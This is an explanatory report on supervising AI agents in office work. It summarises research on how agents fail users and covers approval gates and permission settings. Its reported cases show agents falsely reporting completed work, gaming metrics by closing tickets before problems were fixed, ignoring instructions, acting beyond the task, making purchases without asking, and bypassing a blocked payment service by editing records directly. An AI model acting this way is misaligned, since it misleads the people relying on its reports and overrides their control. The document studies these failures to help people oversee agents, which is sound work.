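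To check the model, two researchers labeled 95 posts without seeing its answers and then settled their disagreements. Measured against their labels, the model had an average precision of 0.95 and an average recall of 0.66. When it reported a particular failure, it was nearly always right, but it missed about a third of the failures the researchers found. It may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because the researchers drew only 25 of the 95 posts at random and chose the rest from posts the model had already flagged. Few random posts describe a failure, so the check provides little evidence about the posts the model should have flagged but didn't.

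| Group | Share of instances | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), wasting time or money (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignored instructions (13.0%), departure from an agreed plan (11.5%), a plan the user didn't want (1.8%), failure to adapt to changes (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False reports of work done (10.3%), false statements about files or systems (3.2%), about the agent's own tools (3.1%) or about sources (0.8%) |
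| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Work outside the task (7.5%), consequential action without asking (4.2%), bypassing a security control (1.3%), needless asking (1.2%), acting outside the assigned role (0.8%), improper use of other agents (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving way to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattery or excessive apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
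| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | A single category |

These percentages are shares of reported failures, not failure rates. Agents getting stuck made up 15.4% of the reported failures, but the posts can't show how often agents get stuck across all their tasks. People rarely write about tasks that went well, and they tend to post about what annoyed or surprised them.

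Most of the communities are also about programming or building AI software. The researchers looked for communities devoted to writing, research and office administration, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and were largely inactive. One programming-heavy community, for users of Anthropic's Claude, supplied 1,989 of the 4,367 posts. MANDATE is therefore a good list of what can go wrong, but a marketing team shouldn't expect to see those failures in the same proportions.

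### The failures users reported

An agent may keep searching, retrying or "thinking" without getting closer to a result. In one survey scenario, which the model wrote from real reports, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app and goes for coffee. Twenty minutes later the agent is still working and has changed nothing, and after half an hour the user reaches the daily usage limit.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes one mechanism behind such cases, the infinite agentic loop, in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions without an effective limit. In one program the paper covers, the loop continues whenever the model requests another web search. The program adds each request to the history in the model's next input, and the model may then request another search. An agent that can't find last year's budget could keep searching this way all afternoon. Linear wouldn't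 mark its session as stale, because the agent would keep reporting activity.

Reports of this failure were most common in two communities whose members run models on their own computers. Mittal and colleagues suspect that these small setups are less stable, so companies that use a vendor's hosted agent may see the failure less often.

**Ignored instructions.** Hannah tells the agent to leave the legal wording at the end of the brief alone, but the agent rewrites it anyway. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure that matters on any task board. Some coding agents ignored requests to mark tasks done only after explicit approval, even when the user objected repeatedly.

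**An agent may depart from an agreed plan.** For example, the agent posts an outline that includes checking the figures with the finance team, Hannah approves it, and the agent skips the check. One user complained, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Approving a plan helps a supervisor correct misunderstandings early but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

**False reports of completed work.** In another scenario, a user asks an agent to create a document and replace a repeated paragraph in three others. The agent reports success, but the new document is empty and the other three haven't changed. When the user objects, the agent repeats that it made the edits. A supervisor who reads only the agent's closing comment would accept all four documents.

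**An agent can do work outside its task.** For example, Hannah asks the agent to correct one date in the brief, and it also moves the deadlines on the designers' work items. Users can easily approve such changes because they may look helpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry had to approve or deny every action, and they still allowed 40% of those that went beyond the task.

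**An agent may take a consequential action without asking.** For example, a recruiter might ask for a shortlist of applicants, and the agent might also send the rejections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case with lower stakes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. Agents can also delete data without asking, which can be much harder to put right.

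In deceptive optimization, an agent appears to succeed without meeting the user's real goal. One company judged its agent by how quickly it resolved customer support tickets. The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. This improved its score because the score depended on the status field, which the agent could change. A team that counts closed work items should therefore ask some of the people who opened them whether the problem is fixed.

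Failure to adapt to changes makes up only 0.5% of the instances, but it can be expensive. In the scenario for this category, an agent processes customer refunds through a payment service until a routine security update makes the service reject its requests. The agent treats the error as a glitch and edits the refund records directly in the database. The records then show refunds that no customer received, and the mistake continues until someone finds it in an audit.

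### What other evidence adds

Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures on Reddit fell from about 31% to 21%, while that of termination and resource failures rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents now follow instructions better, so people give them longer tasks, on which the agents can waste more time. That is plausible, but because shares add up to 100%, a drop in complaints about ignored instructions would raise every other share even if nothing else had changed.

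Records of actual work show a different trend. Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but a growing share of them involved violations of explicit constraints. Over the whole period, these violations appeared in 38.3% of episodes, false reports in 22.6% and unrequested work in 10.2%.

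The two studies don't show whether agents have become better at following instructions. Tang and colleagues include a category for faulty code but none for running on, so their shares aren't directly comparable with those from Reddit. People may also still correct ignored instructions on the spot but no longer post about them. Still, ignored instructions and false reports rank high in both sources, so a supervisor could sensibly check for them first.

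In the coding sessions, about 90% of failure episodes did no harm beyond giving the developer extra work and reducing their trust in the agent. Only 9.33% of episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation, and in more than nine out of ten of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. These figures leave out failures that nobody noticed, because the researchers counted only those that drew an objection.

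Wang and colleagues studied 695 public incidents from two databases, covering ordinary chatbots as well as agents. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in 152 nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Deloitte, for example, delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, which an outside academic found after publication. The incident counts reflect what journalists and campaigners report, so they don't measure how common each failure is. The researchers also found that an unnoticed error usually stays in a document when a person reviews each output, whereas an agent working alone for many steps can build further actions on it.

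None of these sources gives the number of tasks attempted. Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, do, because they built a simulated company with email, chat, calendars, files and business systems. They ran one agent on 17 different language models, had it find an employee's outstanding tasks and let it carry them out. Software then compared the company's records before and after, without relying on the agent's own account. The 4,943 attempts ended as follows:

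| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 49.8% |
| The agent stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked | 17.9% |
| Right target, but wrong or incomplete content | 15.0% |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 10.2% |
| The agent reported the work done but made no change that counted | 5.3% |
| Other errors | 1.9% |

The rate of false reports varied widely by model. With GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, 27.5% of attempts ended in one, compared with at most 14.8% with any other model. A team therefore can't assume that its experience with one agent will apply to another, or even to the same agent after the vendor changes the model.

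An agent can do good work but send it to the wrong place, a risk that MANDATE doesn't list separately. In one case the agent was supposed to share a document with three outside contacts but shared it with a colleague instead. A reviewer who read only the document would have found nothing wrong.

Stopping to ask was the most common problem in the simulation, but unnecessary questions make up only 1.2% of the Reddit reports. Every action in the simulation was authorized in advance, so a question counted as a failure to finish. A human supervisor might have welcomed some of those questions.

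### What users remember and what they notice

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents often. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Participants first described a time when delegated work had gone wrong. Each then read about five of the 23 failure categories, with one scenario of about 150 words per category. For each failure, they said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and whether they would delegate similar tasks again.

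Unprompted, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure, and the answers covered 14 categories. When shown the scenarios, participants recognized every category from their own experience. Flattery and excessive apology had happened to 13 of the 16 people who rated that category, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of people who had experienced a category was almost uncorrelated with how often people recalled it (−0.06) and with its rank on Reddit (0.03).

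A manager who asks a team whether anything has gone wrong with the agent will probably get a short and misleading list. Asking about specific failures, such as "Has it ever said it updated a document when it hadn't?", should bring out more. But a vivid example can also persuade people that something similar happened to them when it didn't.

People generally expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice. Across the 23 categories, seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the seriousness of bypassing a security control at 4.24 and exposing information at 4.14, compared with 1.93 for asking needlessly and 1.83 for making false statements about the agent's own tools. They also rated taking consequential actions without asking, falsely reporting work as done, and using other agents improperly as serious and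 hard to notice.

When Hannah delegates a campaign brief to an agent, she will notice a needless question because it interrupts her. She may not notice if the agent says it checked the budget but didn't, because the brief can look the same either way.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category and part of the pattern may come from who they were. People who had not experienced a failure but found it plausible rated it 0.60 points more serious and 0.48 points harder to notice than people who had experienced it. Thirteen of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had not experienced it, while 15 of the 17 who rated giving way to the user against the evidence had.

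People can also report only the failures they noticed. One rater in 14 knew of an agent exposing information to them or about them, but the others could have missed a leak, since an agent can send data elsewhere without showing any sign of it in its reply. The survey results support this concern, because people reported more experience with the kinds of failure they found easier to notice.

Respondents who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate similar work again than those who had only read about one. The researchers cite earlier findings that people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn of it from experience. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because the survey recruited frequent users and so left out anyone who had stopped using agents after a bad failure.

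### Common failures with little research behind them

Mittal and colleagues also examined how much research exists on each category. They used AI agents to search for seven signs of an established field, including influential papers, benchmarks and workshops. The search found 214 items, of which only 20 dealt with an agent that acts for a user and has to meet that user's expectations. Research tended to be less developed on the failures that more participants had experienced, with a correlation of −0.46.

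The clearest example is an agent that keeps running without making progress. Of the 17 people who rated this failure, 11 had experienced it, but the search found only three papers on remedies, none of which studied an agent working for a user. Researchers haven't settled on a name for the problem. By contrast, research on information exposure is among the three best-established fields, though only one participant had experienced it.

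The researchers don't conclude that leaks get too much attention, since a single leak can do great harm. They also acknowledge that their search missed some work. Even so, a team choosing an agent shouldn't rely on published test scores to show whether the agent will stop when it should.

### Regretting an action when the result is good

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes a form of dissatisfaction called delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it did it competently, but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. The paper distinguishes this from the loss of trust that follows a bad result, and from automation surprise, an aviation research term for the confusion people feel when a machine does something correct but unexpected.

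Twenty computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
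| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One wrote that it was risky to let the agent send an unchecked email, "but it did a good job". Users can regret an agent's action even when it does exactly what they told it to do. Another student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to pause in case something needed adding or leaving out.

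Students wanted the agent to ask before it sent an email, but high stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. Submitting the wrong file could hurt their grade, yet they could check the agent's answer before acting on it. Pochampally and colleagues think students reacted differently to the email because it had already reached another person and couldn't be taken back, though they acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways as well.

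Smaller actions can also bother people. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them. According to the researchers, the students minded not being told about the file, rather than the file itself.

The students' comments support the idea of delegation regret better than the ratings do. The email task also had the lowest success score, so the poor quality of some emails may have lowered trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order with the same agent and knew the emails went to a test account. People emailing real customers may well react more strongly.

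### What users changed afterward

Survey participants also described what they did after a failure, or would do if they experienced one. Mittal and colleagues sorted the lasting changes into new instructions, tighter permissions, more manual checking and other, less common measures. New instructions were the most common, making up 36% of the changes described by people who had experienced a failure. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to check its work themselves after false reports or deceptive optimization.

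Rewriting the instructions is quick and helps when the original request was unclear. It is a weak remedy when an agent ignored a clear instruction, because the agent may ignore the new one too. Restricting permissions would be more reliable in that case. Yet people who had experienced a failure more often changed their instructions or checked more, while those who had only imagined one leaned toward restricting permissions. Changing permissions may require an administrator's help or block work the agent usually does well.

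One participant threw away everything an agent had changed and redid the small fix by hand. This person now spells out the limits of each task and reviews the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another stopped an agent that was expanding a task, and now agrees on the scope before work begins and limits time and retries. Both rated their failures near the bottom of the scale for seriousness, although both had discarded work. A team that records only serious failures would miss this lost work, so it should also record the time people spend on corrections.

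The researchers want the products to take over some of this effort. Before a consequential task, an agent could do a dry run that shows the user each step it plans to take. While it works, the interface could group its actions by goal instead of listing them chronologically. Afterward, the system could supply its own evidence, such as screenshots or a short replay, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. The researchers haven't tested whether any of these designs would help people notice more failures.

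## Choosing and describing the work to delegate

A supervisor can prevent some of these failures by choosing suitable work and describing it well before an agent starts. Both take time, so the supervisor has to judge whether delegating a task will take less effort than doing it themselves.

### Criteria for choosing a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for passing work between people and AI systems, lists properties of a task that matter for delegation. They include criticality (how serious a failure would be), verifiability (how reliably someone can check the result) and reversibility (whether someone can undo the effects). A supervisor also needs to consider how clear the goal is and how well they know the work.

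A goal is clear enough if two colleagues would agree on whether the agent had reached it. "List every date in the launch slides" passes that test, but "make the brief more exciting" doesn't. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, supports this criterion. Several models scored highest on extracting information and annotating documents, while loosely specified requests, such as improving a file's appearance, tended to be harder.

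Hannah can check a list of dates against the slides in a minute or two, but she can't check a sales forecast until the campaign is over. When a result is hard to check, *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends "contract-first decomposition", which *DelegateEval* (2026) explains as the person delegating dividing the job until each part has a reliable test of completion. If Hannah needs a budget recommendation, she could ask an agent to collect the spending figures for the last three campaigns and calculate what each new customer cost. She could then check both against the accounts and make the recommendation herself.

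A supervisor should ask whether anyone could undo an error and whom it would harm in the meantime. If an agent misfiles a work item, a colleague can move it back. If it wrongly rejects a job applicant, the company can reopen the application, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. The applicant also can't see the board where someone might notice the mistake. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' experiment likewise wanted the agent to check with them mainly before sending an email.

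Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira* recommends starting with one routine, reversible task, such as updating a third-party software package. For project managers, Atlassian's *AI agents in project management* suggests status reports, tidying the backlog or flagging risks. Status reports need more caution than this suggests. A report is easy to correct, but if a manager moves two designers to another project because of a mistaken "on track", correcting the report won't recover the week of work lost.

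The supervisor's knowledge of the work matters at every stage. In *Management as AI superpower*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, business professor Ethan Mollick argues that experts give better instructions, notice more errors and correct them better. He asked a class of mostly executive MBA students to create a startup in four days with AI tools. Few had written code before, yet most of their prototypes had a working core feature, which Mollick credits to their experience in fields such as medicine and management. The exercise had no comparison group, and a classroom prototype can fail without hurting anyone. People can delegate work they don't understand when failure would be harmless, but otherwise they need a colleague who can check it.

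Meeting one of these criteria doesn't make up for failing another. A clear goal, for example, doesn't make an irreversible error acceptable. Often, though, only one step of a task is unsuitable, and the supervisor can delegate the rest.

### How well agents do office work

*ShellBench* (2026) describes TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark that gave agents 175 tasks in a simulated software company and scored their work at weighted checkpoints. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) cites a completion rate of only 24–30% for the best agent. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and newer benchmarks more closely resemble the work on a task board.

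Zapier, which makes software that connects business applications, ranks models on more than 600 private tasks from six departments in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Each task gives the agent one request in a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets. The agent can't ask questions. When the agent stops, software checks the company's data against a list of conditions and ignores the agent's own report. The agent passes only if every condition holds.

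In one example, the agent has to mark the Meridian Corp deal as won and notify the right team. Three deals have nearly the same name, and the spreadsheets contain outdated exchange rates and customer categories. The agent also has to find the email with the rules on whom to notify. Those rules require a message to the support team as well, because the parent company has an open critical complaint. An agent that does all this but also notifies the wrong sales team still fails.

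The best scores in early December 2026 were as follows:

| Department | Tasks completed correctly | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Operations | 68% | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Finance | 65% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Sales | 59% | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Support | 46% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| HR | 43% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs Zapier's private tasks but scores them differently. Its score is the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking a guardrail, which is a business rule the agent must follow. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 48.6% in July, when every model broke some rules. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, at 79.3%. It completed about 94% of the objectives, so it lost more points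 by breaking rules than by leaving work unfinished. A supervisor who checks only whether the requested change happened would miss most of those failures.

Simple requests are still safer to delegate than complicated ones. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 420 requests in Chinese from a simulated company of 75 employees, each within one business function, such as finance or legal affairs. Some requests expressed a single intention. Others needed a chain of steps, such as finding the head of the design department, looking up that person's main email account and turning on an out-of-office message. The hardest combined several demands, such as filtering records and acting only if a condition held. The 124 tested combinations of model, surrounding software and tool access passed between 22.6% and 76.4% of the tasks, with a median of 67.9%. All 124 did best on the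 single-intention requests.

Agents also have trouble when several files must agree. A report might, for instance, contain plausible figures but contradict the workbook it came from. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored presentations, documents and spreadsheets, as well as jobs that combined them. The best setup averaged 42.25 points out of 100 overall and 30.62 on the combined jobs. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't shares of tasks completed. The main comparison covered only two models, neither among the strongest now available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) draws 200 tasks from a standardized exam in office software. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 53.0% and 68.8% on them.

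Long projects are harder still. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks set in projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. In June, the leading model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Stronger models tended to fail because they missed requirements, including some hidden in the files. They passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the request, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Newer models lead the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. But its Elo ratings, like those in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compare models with one another and don't show how many tasks they complete.

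The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, and human judges compare the agents' work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark was released. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% in July. Many of the projects involve architecture, 3D design or video, so these results are weak evidence about routine office work.

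No single benchmark can show how often an agent will fail on Hannah's briefs. A team can get a better estimate by recording how its own agent does on 20 or 30 similar tasks. The benchmarks do suggest starting with one clear request in one system, and putting the relevant rules in the description rather than leaving them in an inbox.

### When delegation saves time

Delegation saves the supervisor time when

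S + R + p × F < D

Here S is the time it takes to specify the task, R the time to review the result, p the probability of failure, F the time to repair a failure and D the time the supervisor would need to do the task.

Suppose Hannah can write a brief in 60 minutes. Describing the task to an agent takes her 8 minutes, and reviewing the draft takes 12. If the draft fails, she needs another 90 minutes to work out what went wrong, correct anything the agent changed elsewhere and write the brief herself. With a 15% chance of failure, she should expect to spend 8 + 12 + 0.15 × 90 = 33.5 minutes, so delegation saves her 26.5 minutes on average. She breaks even when the chance of failure is (60 − 8 − 12) / 90, or about 44%.

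The best AutomationBench results fall on both sides of that line. At a 32% failure rate, as in marketing, delegating would take Hannah about 49 minutes. At 57%, as in HR, it would take 71 minutes, and she would do better to write the brief herself. Zapier's tasks contain deliberate traps and the agent can't ask for help, so a real team's failure rate could be much lower.

Mollick applies a similar rule to figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of seven hours to do a task and about one hour to check an AI's version, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models matched or beat the experts 72% of the time. Mollick estimates that trying the AI first would save three hours per task. Of the remaining four hours, checking takes about one and redoing failed tasks averages about two, which leaves about an hour for writing the request and waiting.

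Describing a task and reviewing the result take time even when the agent succeeds, so small tasks are often poor candidates for delegation. If Hannah could do a task in 15 minutes but would need 20 to describe and review it, delegating it would take her longer even with a perfect agent. Repeated tasks can be better candidates because she can reuse the description. If she uses one description for ten weekly reports, the time spent writing it comes to less than a minute per report.

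A reader of One Useful Thing objected that the rule counts repeated attempts as pure waste, even though explaining an idea and judging the results often improve the idea. The objection is fair for a new campaign concept but matters less for a routine status report.

More seriously, the rule leaves out failures that nobody detects. If Hannah stopped reviewing the drafts, she would find no failures and the rule would count only 8 minutes of her time, making careless supervision look the most efficient.

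To correct this, let d be the share of failures that her review catches and L the average cost of one that gets through. The expected cost becomes

S + R + p × (d × F + (1 − d) × L)

If Hannah catches 80% of failures, the expected time is 30.8 minutes plus 3% of L. Delegation then stops saving time once L, the loss from an undetected failure, exceeds about 16 hours of work. A typing error in an internal brief causes a far smaller loss than that, but a wrong price in a printed brochure could cause a far larger one, and customers or colleagues would bear part of it.

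The agent's own report may not help Hannah catch failures. In one analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that Anthropic's Opus had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Hannah can estimate d by having a colleague recheck some of the results she has accepted.

### Rewriting a vague work item

Asana advises users to give an agent "a clear ask and constraints." Suppose Hannah writes this instead:

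> Autumn brief. Please write up the kickoff in the usual format. Needs to go to the design agency this week.

A colleague who attended the kickoff would probably understand. An agent has to guess which format is usual, which documents are current and whether "needs to go to the design agency" is an instruction to send it. Here is a better version:

> **Write the autumn campaign brief**
>
> Purpose: The design agency will use this brief to plan and price its work. Accuracy matters more than speed.
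>
> Inputs: Use the attached kickoff transcript, launch slides and brief template. Use last year's brief for layout only.
>
> Limits: Write no more than two pages, in a new document in the Autumn Campaign project. Keep the template's legal wording unchanged.
>
> Do not: Send or share anything outside the company, change other work items, or mark this task complete.
>
> Done when: Every section is filled in or marked "not decided". Every date and price has a note giving its source. The channel budgets add up to the total. Your closing comment lists what you changed and what you couldn't confirm.
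>
> Stop and ask if: The sources disagree on a date, price or audience, you can't open a file, or three searches for the same information fail. Post the question here and wait.

Knowing the purpose helps the agent make choices that Hannah didn't foresee. An agency can't price "some social media posts", so an agent that knows what the brief is for has a reason to specify how many posts to include and in what format. The sentence about accuracy discourages the agent from guessing at missing details to meet the deadline.

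Naming the inputs makes the agent less likely to copy last year's prices or miss a rule because it searched the wrong place. If the agency has special billing rules, Hannah should attach them. In the Meridian task, a person who knew the notification policy could have pasted it into the request so that the agent didn't need to search for it.

The limits keep the agent from doing extra work that Hannah would have to read or remove. They also protect the legal wording, which an agent might try to improve because it sounds stiff. The prohibitions cover actions that would affect things outside the document. Without them, the agent could reasonably take the original request as permission to email the agency.

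A test for whether the task is complete makes false or empty reports easier to spot. Hannah can follow the notes to the sources and add up the budgets herself. The instruction "make sure it's accurate" would give her nothing to check. Letting the agent write "not decided" also matters, because it may invent an answer if it must fill every section.

The last line is meant to prevent both guessing and endless searching. It gives specific conditions because "ask if unsure" works only if the agent recognizes its own uncertainty.

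Many professions already have documents of this kind, and Mollick says they work well as instructions for AI. His examples are film directors' shot lists, software requirements and the US Marines' five-paragraph orders. Another reader of the newsletter suggested having the AI interview the user and draft the document from the answers. That can save time, provided the supervisor reads the draft and adds any limits that didn't come up in the interview.

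*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tested structured descriptions on ten small programming tasks. Agents received each task either as an ordinary request from a competent colleague or as a "contract" with headings such as objective, non-goals, authority, required evidence and acceptance criteria. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent changed files outside its task, so the contracts made no difference to the quality of the work.

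The contracts did change what the agents reported. The share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers rated the evidence at 4.73 with a contract and 3.90 without one. Every agent listed the remaining risks when a template required it, and none did otherwise. A supervisor should therefore ask for the evidence they want to see, though the agents took 38% longer with a contract.

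The reviewers in this experiment were language models from the same family as the agents, and people might have rated the reports differently. The ordinary requests were also clear and the tasks easy, so the results don't show how much Hannah's longer description would improve on her vague one, which left out information the agent needed.

### The argument for anticipatory oversight

Hannah does much of her supervising when she writes the description, before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call this "anticipatory oversight" in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* and argue that agents make it necessary. If a person approves every action, the agent saves little work. If the person reviews only overall patterns, harm may happen before a pattern is visible.

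Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings when the calendar is full or the request seems minor, and each refusal looks reasonable. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week most of the people it has turned away are students, although the leader considers mentoring them an important duty. Someone approving the refusals one by one might never notice the pattern. The leader needed to tell the agent beforehand that students have priority.

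Baum and colleagues call such advance guidance a "normative agenda". It contains the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions under which it must return to a person. Hannah's work item has all four. Her statement that accuracy matters more than speed counts as a consideration because it guides the agent's choice without dictating it.

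The idea builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes what people do when they oversee a machine instead of operating it. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. As the machine does more by itself, monitoring becomes harder and people's attention drifts. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervisors should put more of their effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterward.

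Management theory describes a similar arrangement for people. In Peter Drucker's model, managers set goals and constraints, let subordinates work on their own, and assess the results. Economists' principal-agent theory adds reporting requirements and ways to detect when subordinates depart from what the principal authorized. It assumes that subordinates have their own interests, which the employer can align with its own through pay or other incentives. Pay doesn't motivate an AI agent, so Baum and colleagues replace conflicting interests with the risk that the agent's behavior doesn't match what the supervisor wants or drifts away from it.

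They see a more important difference in how a subordinate comes to understand the job. A new employee learns from training, from colleagues and from watching what annoys the client. A manager can ask, "Do you see why this matters?" and correct any misunderstanding the answer reveals. An agent hasn't learned the job this way, and it may answer the manager's question well but still not act accordingly. The supervisor therefore has to write down much of what a colleague would already know.

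Mollick is more comfortable with the comparison than Baum and colleagues, and calls the skills needed to work with agents "management 101". They agree on what to do, since Mollick's students succeeded by turning their professional knowledge into explicit instructions. They disagree about how far to trust a smooth conversation with an agent. Baum and colleagues are more convincing here, because agents falsely report completed work often enough that their assurances are weak evidence.

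Nobody can write down everything in advance, so Baum and colleagues propose a cycle in which the supervisor writes the agenda, inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The research leader might discover the priority for students only after seeing a week of refusals, so some harm can occur before the revision. The cycle also takes time that busy supervisors may not have.

Another objection is that careful documents can create an illusion of control, because a company could keep detailed agendas and inspection records without changing anything its agents do. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say their requirements make it easier to recognize but don't remove it. Their argument is philosophical, and they haven't tested whether supervisors who work this way prevent more harm.

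Their account also assumes one supervisor, and they leave cases with several to later work. On a task board, an administrator may write the agent's standing instructions, while Hannah writes the task description and a third person sets the rule that starts the run. If these instructions conflict, someone has to decide which prevails, preferably before the first task.

### Which limits belong in settings

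An agent can read "Do not send anything outside the company" and still send an email. Atlassian warns that "instructions can be forgotten, misread, or overridden", and that a real limit has to hold no matter what anyone tells the agent. Atlassian sells the controls it recommends, but its point is sound. Baum and colleagues likewise treat an agenda as only an intention unless a mechanism makes the agent follow it.

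A limit belongs in the settings when breaking it once could do serious or lasting harm and software can recognize the forbidden action. Sending an email meets both conditions. "Accuracy matters more than speed" has to remain an instruction, because no setting can measure it. Hannah's limits divide as follows:

| Limit | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Don't send anything outside the company | Settings: give the agent no email tool |
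| Don't share the document with outsiders | Settings: restrict sharing in the document program |
| Don't change other work items | Settings: restrict editing rights |
| Don't mark the task complete | Settings: restrict who can make that change of status |
| Leave the legal wording unchanged | Settings if the program can lock the text, otherwise an instruction and a comparison with the template |
| Write no more than two pages | Instruction, since Hannah can easily shorten the draft |
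| Ask when sources disagree | Instruction, since recognizing a disagreement takes judgment |

Besides permissions, Jira offers several ways to enforce such limits. A transition condition restricts who or what may move an item to another status, a validator blocks the move if, for example, a required field is empty, and an approval step holds the item until a person agrees. Atlassian points out that adding an agent to a transition determines only when the agent runs, so an administrator has to set up any approval step separately.

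Atlassian gives the example of an agent that is allowed to tidy a list of work but needs approval to raise priorities above a certain level. A team that writes this limit only in the agent's instructions is relying on the agent to stop itself.

If a Jira agent works with Hannah's permissions, removing its right to edit other work items would also remove hers, so the agent needs its own account. Jira also can't control what an outside agent does with its own tools, such as an email connection, so someone has to restrict those in the agent's own software.

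Hannah should keep the prohibitions in her description even after an administrator has enforced them. Otherwise, an agent that is blocked from emailing the agency may spend half an hour looking for another way to send the brief. If the company can't block the email tool, she can give the agent a task that ends with the draft, leave out the agency's address and send the brief herself.

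## Approving an agent's plans and actions

Some actions are useful enough to let an agent take, but too risky to allow without review. Hannah may want an agent to email the design agency, for example, but only after she has read the message. An approval gate makes this possible, but its protection depends on which actions it covers and how carefully people read the requests.

### What the gates cover

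Asana's approval gates mainly control who can access information. Asana calls consent before any privacy-sensitive action "a hard constraint built into the system." According to its help pages, an agent always needs consent to remove someone from a task or project. It also needs consent to add members to a private project, delete a task it didn't create, or give someone access to a task by assigning it to them or adding them as a collaborator.

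Asana lets an agent make other changes with large effects without approval, such as changing due dates and updating tasks in bulk. An agent could move the deadlines on forty design tasks without asking, but would have to ask before removing one collaborator from one of them. Email isn't on Asana's list of actions that need approval, so Hannah should have the agent email a colleague as a test before she relies on it to ask first.

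The actions that require approval can also change. An agent would normally need consent to add a non-public task to another project, but Asana has temporarily suspended this requirement. The Asana partner i.DO welcomed the approval requests in a forum post, *Exciting new approval process for AI teammates*, but wasn't sure when an agent would make them.

An approval request may also reach the wrong person. When a rule starts an Asana agent, the agent runs with the rule owner's access by default, so the request may go to someone who wrote the rule months ago and knows nothing about the task.

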